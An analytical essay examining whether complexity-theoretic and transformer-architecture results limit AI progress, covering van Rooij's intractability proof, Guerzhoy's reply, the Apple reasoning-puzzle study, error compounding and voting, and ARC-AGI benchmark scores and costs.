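Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a theorem with a formal proof. They accept that thinking is computation, and therefore that human-level AI is possible in principle. What they deny is that anyone could build it in practice by training a machine on data:

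1. To build human-like AI by machine learning is to solve a problem called AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would provide a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so it has no fast method.
4. So AI-by-Learning has no fast method either, and any AI that people can afford to build will fail to behave like a human.

"Fast" here means polynomial, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024)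 recounts that computer scientists came to treat NP-hardness as sufficient reason to call a problem intractable.

AI-by-Learning features a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, and each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a human might show in it. The situation is a string of n binary digits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, only those in a smaller set B_s are human-like in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

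Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of choosing behaviours at random, so A only has to beat chance by a margin ε(n). Ingenia's method only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, as long as they eventually stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose 1 per cent of behaviours are human-like in each situation, n is 100 and d is 1. A program that gets 2 per cent of situations right would be good enough, and the method would need to find one only once in a hundred attempts.

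The Perfect-vs-Chance problem starts with a source of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. By assumption, either some fast program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by pretending that each x is a situation and each y is the human response:

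- Give M samples of the pairs, with K set to k, and let it produce a program A.
- Test A on fresh pairs and record how often it predicts y.
- Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
- If the best program clearly beats 50 per cent, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

M will eventually find a program that beats chance if a perfect one exists, but cannot if no program of that size beats chance. Suppose one in a hundred runs of M succeeds, reaching 51 per cent accuracy. Five hundred runs will then include a success more than 99 per cent of the time, and a million fresh pairs are more than enough to tell 51 per cent from 50. So M would give Ingenia a fast and almost error-free way to solve an NP-hard problem. Complexity theorists think this is impossible, so M should not exist.

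Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that real attempts to reach situations of human-level complexity will consume an "astronomical" amount of time and data. They expect any system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, since a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole. They think all this underestimates the difficulty, because Ingenia has advantages that real engineers lack: noiseless data, access to any method anyone will ever invent, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists.

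### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof uses D inconsistently. D is the distribution of human behaviour in premise 1, but in premise 2 it is the source of the pairs that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may be any distribution that a fast program can sample. A method that learned human behaviour very well might learn nothing from those pairs. It would then be useless for Perfect-vs-Chance, and no contradiction would follow.

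Guerzhoy quotes the proof's appendix, which requires Ingenia's method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof can succeed with that requirement, but it then concerns a method that learns every pattern a fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method is likely to do that. A cryptographic hash function, for example, is quick to compute, but it scrambles its input so thoroughly that seeing many outputs does not help anyone predict the next. Predicting the output of Turing's small number program is the same kind of problem.

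Human behaviour has far more structure than that. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to have the regularities of natural images. A learning method can have an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for patterns of the right kind. The networks that won the ImageNet contests had an inductive bias that suited photographs.

Guerzhoy also tests the proof on ImageNet. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels of ImageNet pictures", every step still holds, so learning to classify ImageNet would be intractable too. But AlexNet learned to do it in under a week. One could object that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas the theorem is about what happens as the problem grows. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. Sorting pictures into light and dark by average brightness is easy to learn at any size, but the proof would make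 that intractable as well.

Guerzhoy reports a partial answer from van Rooij, who considers it significant that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample. Human behaviour plausibly meets this condition, if thinking is a computation that brains carry out quickly. But hash functions and gibberish that no person would write also meet it, so the condition does little to make the proof specific to human behaviour.

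The 2024 paper offers material for a better defence. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can apply any belief to any new problem and can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper. The behaviour to be learned would then include people working out hash functions by hand. Guerzhoy considers this defence but doubts that it works. Including the written intermediate steps in the data makes the learning easier, while leaving them out makes the problem unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. And if a published program already does the same computation, a learner can use it.

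Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy's objection only invalidates the proof that human behaviour is infeasible to learn, but he does not claim to have shown that it is feasible.

### Hard formulas and easy ones

A problem with some hard cases can also have easy ones, and the clearest example is satisfiability (SAT), the standard NP-hard problem. A SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. With 300 variables there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. If clauses may contain three variables, nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

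If no clause has more than two variables, the problem is easy. For example, a formula might have the clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "not b or c". If b were false, the first clause would require a to be true and the second would require it to be false. So b must be true, and the third clause then requires c to be true. Deductions like these can solve any formula with at most two variables per clause in a number of steps roughly proportional to its length.

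Many formulas with three variables per clause are also easy. A random one with 300 variables and 600 clauses nearly always has many solutions, and simple programs find one immediately. The hardest random formulas have about 4.3 clauses per variable, or about 1,280 clauses for 300 variables. Around this ratio, random formulas switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. Engineers who check chip designs solve some formulas with a million variables, because real designs have structure that programs can exploit.

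NP-hardness describes the worst case, meaning that no fast method handles every formula unless P equals NP. It does not determine how hard a particular formula or family of formulas is. Human behaviour corresponds to one family, and van Rooij's theorem does not establish whether that family resembles the two-variable formulas or the hardest random ones.

NP-hardness does not determine how fast the worst case grows, either. Many researchers had assumed that 3-SAT takes exponentially many steps, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Popular AI reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its AI systems had disproved this conjecture, and published the argument along with a version for Lean. P may still differ from NP, because the number of steps can grow faster than any polynomial but slower than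 an exponential. For example, 2^√n is about a billion at n = 900, whereas 2^900 is about 10^271.

The theorem describes growth and does not give a number for any particular n, so it does not justify the word "astronomical", let alone a forecast for the next few decades. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the related objection that arguments from complexity ignore constant factors, additional resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

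Guerzhoy also points out that evolution, a physical process, has already produced human-level language. If producing such minds were intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This does not directly contradict van Rooij's theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. But it makes it hard to believe any broader claim that minds are intractable to produce. Children also do learn human behaviour from samples, helped by inductive biases from evolution.

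A forecaster reading the paper in 2024 should have accepted that, under standard assumptions, there is a limit in principle on machines that must learn from every distribution a fast program can sample. Nothing has changed that limit since. It gave little reason to expect slower progress in AI, because no developer needs such a machine.

### The Unique Games Conjecture and limits that people share

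Some hardness results apply directly to tasks people want done. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of OpenAI's proof circulated.

A unique game is a network of points that each need a colour. Every link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if two rules clash. The conjecture was about networks where a few rules must be broken. With enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold at once from those in which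 at most 1 per cent can.

This matters because many practical problems are at least as hard. Aaronson explains that, for a range of optimisation problems, the result makes it NP-hard to get even slightly better approximations than a standard technique, semidefinite programming, provides. One of these problems is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. A fast method that guaranteed 89 per cent on every network would prove that P equals NP.

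That bound applies to the task itself, so it limits a human planner as much as a computer, unless brains can do something that no fast computer can, as Penrose supposed. Both can still do better than 87.8 per cent on many real networks, because the bound concerns only what can be guaranteed in the worst case. The hardness of a task therefore cannot by itself show that machines will fall short of people. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a change leaves untouched. The problem is intractable in general, but, as Guerzhoy notes, nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, so a machine would not have to either.

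Mathematics also has limits that humans and AI share. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, if a widely believed conjecture related to P versus NP is true, infinitely many theorems of simple propositional logic have no proof of feasible length in any conventional proof system. Their proofs would be too long for either a mathematician or an AI to write out.

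## Long step-by-step problems and the limits of the transformer

Some tasks that a laptop finishes instantly appear impossible for a transformer that must answer immediately. The proofs apply to one design, as Minsky and Papert's did. A transformer can do far more if it writes down intermediate steps, so the practical questions are how many steps it needs and how often it gets one wrong.

### Why a single pass is shallow

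A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list with information from earlier tokens, a process called attention, and then transforms the result. It does this for all tokens at the same time. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so a model with 100 layers does about 100 rounds of computation before it produces the next token, whether the input has ten tokens or 100,000.

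Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such shallow machines can solve TC0. It contains the problems that networks of threshold units can solve with a fixed number of layers, if the number of units grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Parity, addition, multiplication and sorting are all in TC0. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) recounts earlier work proving that a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0, even with ideal weights. The proof assumes that the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision.

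Several ordinary tasks probably lie outside TC0. They include deciding whether a route of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another, solving systems of linear equations, and simulating any given finite-state machine, a device that has a few possible states and changes state with each symbol it reads. A shell game with five cups is such a machine. The task is to say where the ball ends up after a list of swaps, and nobody knows a fixed number of layers that is enough for lists of every length, although a fixed number is enough with four cups.

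Nobody has proved that these tasks are outside TC0, so the limit is conditional, like those that assume P differs from NP. It also doesn't specify a length at which a model must fail. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, as with parity. A million swaps would need only 20 rounds. Real models have enough layers for that, although they may not learn this method in training.

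### What written steps add

With a chain of thought, the model writes a token, then reads it and everything before it on the next pass. Each token gets its own pass through all the layers, and the text serves as memory. In the shell game, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each pass then needs only the last position and the next swap, so 1,000 swaps take about 1,000 short notes.

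Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the added power depends on the number of written steps:

| Steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | slightly more at most, and still not the route problem |
| about n | simulate any finite-state machine |
| about n² | solve the route problem |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

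They found no concrete problem for which log n steps would help. To prove the gains, they had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, writing one token for each step of the machine. The difficult part is looking up what the machine last stored at a given place, and they built this lookup from slightly modified standard transformer parts. As with the universal approximation theorem, the result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

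Transformers that answer at once are limited in principle, but transformers that write out intermediate steps can overcome that limit by generating enough tokens. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n steps means 1,000 tokens of notes and n² steps means a million, which takes at least a thousand times as much inference compute. Merrill and Sabharwal thought that a polynomial number of passes through a large model was "likely intractable in practice", which is a claim about the compute required. A forecaster in 2023 should have expected models that answer immediately to keep failing on long problems, and should have watched how much text developers could afford to let a model write.

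### Apple's puzzles

By 2025, developers were selling reasoning models, which they had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In June of that year, six researchers at Apple reported that these models failed on long problems too. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
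- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of coloured checkers by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

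The non-reasoning models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On larger ones, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both kinds. This happened at around eight or nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi and, for most models, at only four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

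In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further and called the chances of such models reaching AGI "truly remote". He noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi by computer in 1957, but also admitted that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

### How many tokens the Tower of Hanoi takes

To move n disks, a player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write one move.

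| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Multiple of the 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | 164 |

The collapse came at eight or nine disks, where the full list of moves takes less than a tenth of the budget. The list doesn't exceed the budget until 13 disks, or 12 if the model writes it out once while thinking and again in its answer.

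### Which objections held up

Lawsen, who credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the study had mistaken limits on output for failures of reasoning. He conceded that the collapse came well before models reached the output limit, and suggested that they were stopping before they had to. One wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early may explain some failures, but not the illegal moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Shojaee and colleagues did drop the runs with more than 12 disks from a later version of their paper.

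Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The study had therefore marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues then restricted the test to fewer than six pairs, but most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Both points are fair, but a model that can write and run a program has no trouble with the puzzle, and its abilities matter more for forecasting what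 AI systems will do than those of a model working without tools.

Breaking the puzzle into smaller pieces did not help much at first. According to The Decoder, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested this approach and found that models did fairly well up to seven disks but collapsed at eight. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro handled harder puzzles than older models could, but still failed on many of the hardest.

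The basic observation held up that reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, made mistakes in long lists of moves well before they ran out of room to write. It is much less clear that these mistakes reflect a fundamental barrier. The TC0 results do not predict them, because these models were writing out their steps. The Tower of Hanoi also doesn't need a long chain of reasoning, since the binary form of a move's number shows which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

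### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it completes N steps without a mistake is

(1 − p)^N

If each step independently has probability p of a mistake, the chance of completing N steps without one is (1 − p)^N. This equals 1/2 when p = 1 − 2^(−1/N), which is about 0.693/N when N is large. Even odds over a million steps therefore require p to be below about 7 in 10 million. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand steps has even odds of completing 693 steps without one.

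By the same formula, cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises accuracy on a single step only from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but it makes the longest task a model has an even chance of completing ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) therefore argues that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. In its experiments, larger models carried out many more steps correctly, even when small models were almost perfect on a single step. It also found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models think before answering reduced it.

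Compounding errors also make a collapse look sudden. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent per move, a model would solve the Tower of Hanoi 86 per cent of the time with five disks, 28 per cent with eight and 0.6 per cent with ten. An abrupt collapse can therefore occur even when a model follows the algorithm with only rare slips, although Utsho and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model is matching patterns instead.

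The simple formula is still wrong in detail. If Claude typically makes its first error with eight disks around move 45, a constant error rate would be about 2.2 per cent per move, and Claude would solve the 31-move puzzle with five disks only half the time. Its actual accuracy on that puzzle was nearly perfect.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula that fits better. In their account, slight errors in attention add up over a long text full of similar tokens, and the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

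1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with independent errors, setting both to 63 per cent accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 300 | 25% | 11% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks and three models, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied the binary rule and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as it had in the Apple study, and the formula fitted the curve. The formula did not fit one model's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did once they made the model use a fixed method. A good fit with two adjustable numbers does not prove that noise in attention is the cause, but they also used the idea to reduce errors. When prompted to label each digit with its place in the number,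 Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### A million moves without a mistake

Computers and communication networks handle rare errors by checking and correcting them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did the same with language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a long chain of thought, and called it separately for each move. Each call contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with one move and the new position, and an ordinary program passed both on to the next call.

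For each move, the program collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the only alternative is a single wrong answer with probability p, the wrong answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

which is roughly p^k when p is small. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead needed, k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves |
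|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | about 10^−456 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3, and the system made every move correctly.

Voting at least tripled the number of calls, to more than three million, almost all of them for the first three votes on each move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By the same formula, a 30-disk puzzle, which takes about a thousand times as many moves, would need a lead of four votes.

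Splitting the task into single moves adds to the cost, because every call has to read the strategy and the position again. But longer pieces soon become far more expensive, because two long answers seldom agree exactly and the votes stop converging. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. At an error rate of one in a thousand, giving each call 1,000 moves multiplies the cost by about 2.7, and 10,000 moves by about 22,000.

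The calculation assumes that errors on the same move are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one on even one move, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues found a few moves with unusually high error rates, including one that took 18 rounds. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly a tenth of the time.

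This is strong evidence against the claim that compounding errors put a fixed limit on the length of tasks language models can complete. The same kind of model that fails within a few hundred moves on its own can make a million moves in a system that checks its work. The experiment is much weaker evidence about problems that nobody knows how to divide up. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and every step was of the same kind. They call the missing part "insight", as opposed to execution, and had only preliminary results on it.

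*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence from a less repetitive task. It responds to pessimism about compounding errors with a 196-step transcript in which a language model works through the hash function MD5 using tool calls. Hash functions are a demanding test because a single wrong bit along the way normally makes the final result wrong.

A forecaster reading the Apple study in June 2025 should have expected unaided models to be unreliable at long exact procedures for some time. But the study gave little reason to expect the same unreliability from systems with tools or error checking, and the million-move result followed within five months.

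### Which "fundamental limits" are theorems

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list five limits that they say scale cannot overcome. Only one of the five, hallucination, rests on theorems about all computable models. Hallucination usually means stating something false as if it were true, but here it covers any wrong answer.

The paper's first theorem uses a method called diagonalisation. The proof starts with any list of models that a program can generate and a list of all possible questions. It defines the "correct" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. The proof is valid, but the answers are correct only because it defines them to contradict the models. A program that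 isn't on the list can compute those answers and get every question right.

A second theorem extends this to infinitely many wrong answers per model. The published proof has a small mistake. Its rule for choosing which model to contradict, k mod (k + 1), always equals k, so it selects each model only once. A rule that selects every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

The third theorem, which is more substantial, applies Turing's result about programs that run forever. It shows that any model that must answer yes or no when asked whether a program will eventually stop will be wrong about infinitely many programs. No tool can remove this limit, because tools are programs too. But a model that may answer "I don't know" can avoid being wrong by running the program for a while, reporting that it stops if it does, and otherwise declining to answer.

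A model of fixed size also cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and the number of examples it needs to learn them grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. Telephone numbers are an example, since knowing a million of them does not help anyone guess the next. A model can avoid this difficulty by looking the number up in a directory, if someone has recorded it.

The other four limits come from the way developers design and train current models:

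| Limit | Basis | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on undecidable questions | theorem about all computable models | none, though a model can decline to answer |
| Hallucination on rare facts | finite model size and data | looking facts up removes much of it |
| Poor use of long contexts | design and training | storing the state outside the model helps, as in the 20-disk experiment |
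| Weak reasoning | training that rewards likely text over valid inference | programs and checkers remove much of it for exact tasks |
| Fragile retrieval | limited room for documents and errors in ranking them | better search helps, but the weakness is in using a tool |
| Poor matching of images and text | unbalanced training on the two | partial help at best |

Mohsin and colleagues themselves recommend remedies such as retrieval, training on a better range of text positions, and different forms of attention. These remedies would make little sense if all five limits were fundamental. A forecaster could have used the paper as a list of weaknesses to track. But only the result about undecidable questions gives a limit that no later design will remove, and that limit applies to every other computer program.

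## The ARC puzzles and the falling price of a solved task

A language model that writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi may only be recalling one, because such programs are common on the web. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles whose rules the solver has not seen before, to try to measure ability without recall.

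Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured cells. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets one more first grid and must produce the matching second grid, with every cell correct. For example, the first grid might show five grey shapes on a black background, and the second only the largest of them, now red. Most people work out the rule after two or three such pairs. Every puzzle has its own rule, as Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, but the rules draw on a small stock of shared concepts.

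Chollet argued that skill is weak evidence of an ability to learn, because a system given enough examples of a task can reach any level of skill at it by storing what worked. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he describes language models up to GPT-4 as stores of millions of small programs, which they "memorize, fetch, apply". A new rule needs a program that is not in the store. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore reports each system's running cost as well as its score.

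### From $4,560 to 67 cents

Language models did poorly for years on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 per cent in 2024, although programs that tried out combinations of basic operations had scored up to 50 per cent. In December 2024, ARC Prize gave 100 hidden puzzles to a preview of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 per cent at $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5 per cent at $4,560 a puzzle. These prices are estimates, because o3 was not yet on sale. People did such puzzles for about $5 each.

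By mid-2026, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 on its lowest setting scored 88.0 per cent for 67 cents a puzzle. o3's best result, roughly a year and a half earlier, cost about 6,800 times as much per puzzle.

The ratio is accurate but overstates the trend. o3's more expensive setting cost 175 times as much as its $26 setting, and the extra attempts only halved the error. Opus 4.8 was 39 times cheaper than the $26 setting and scored better. The price fell by a factor of about 360 a year measured from the expensive setting, but only about 11 a year measured from the $26 setting. The larger figure mostly reflects how wasteful it was to try each puzzle a thousand times.

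The second version, ARC-AGI-2, kept the format and made the rules harder. ARC Prize published the 2025 figures in the table.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | mid-2026 | Opus 4.8, low | 88.0% | $0.67 |
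| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | winner of the public contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | refinement system built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | mid-2026 | Opus 4.8, low | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | mid-2026 | Opus 4.8, high | 72.1% | $2.74 |

### What a row of zeros can show

When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini both scored 0.0 per cent. In May, Chollet and colleagues reported 3 per cent for o3. Sceptics compared these results with those of earlier models and saw almost no improvement. Developers had made their models vastly larger, yet the models still could not do puzzles that ordinary people solve without training. The sceptics inferred that the models lacked general intelligence, that developing it would require scientific discoveries nobody was close to making, and that AGI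 by 2030 was therefore very unlikely.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November, 18 months after o3 scored 3 per cent.

The zeros were accurate, but they were little help in predicting later scores. Errors can compound here as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If a puzzle takes ten inferences, a model that gets each one right 60 per cent of the time solves 0.6 per cent of such puzzles. At 90 per cent accuracy per inference it solves 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it solves 90 per cent. A model could therefore improve all the way to 60 per cent accuracy per inference and still score near zero. The designers had also picked puzzles that were hard for the AI of the day, so the scores were bound to start low.

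Most of the models in the row also answered without a long chain of thought. Chollet had written in December 2024 that nobody could have got o3's results by applying more compute to GPT-4. His claim was about a particular design, and it has held up reasonably well. The sceptics extended it to whatever developers might build next, even though o3 had just taken ARC-AGI-1 scores from 5 per cent to over 75. From the scores available in spring 2025, nobody could fairly conclude whether success might be one model generation away or many.

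Some sceptics did expect AI to beat the test within a few years, and said in advance that even a perfect score would not amount to AGI. Their forecast for 2030 could still prove right, but they now need other evidence to support it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people new to the game. A full score means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

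Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started near zero. The best model at launch scored 0.50 per cent, R&D World reported. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

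ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the other, the provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the history when it gets long. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2 per cent.

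The adapter seems at least as fair as the standard harness for comparing models with human players, because people do not lose their train of thought after every move. The standard harness, which gives the lower score, makes models from different companies comparable, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with it.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised the test's designers, who had expected AI to still need much more trial and error than people even after it could finish the games.

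Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. For the price of Astra's run, it could have paid people for more than a thousand finished games, far more than the hidden test contains. Most of that fee is for the person's time. Electricity equal to the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

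With o3, a better score had meant a far bigger bill, but Astra scored higher for less money when it reasoned more. On the standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent for $49,791 with reasoning switched off, and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 with reasoning at its maximum. A player who works out a game's rules early needs fewer moves, which lowers the cost.

### Training for the test

Developers know about these tests and want to do well on them. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. A year later, some language models that were given the puzzles as grids of numbers named the right colours for the numbers without being told the colours, according to *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis. They could hardly have done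 this without having seen ARC material in training.

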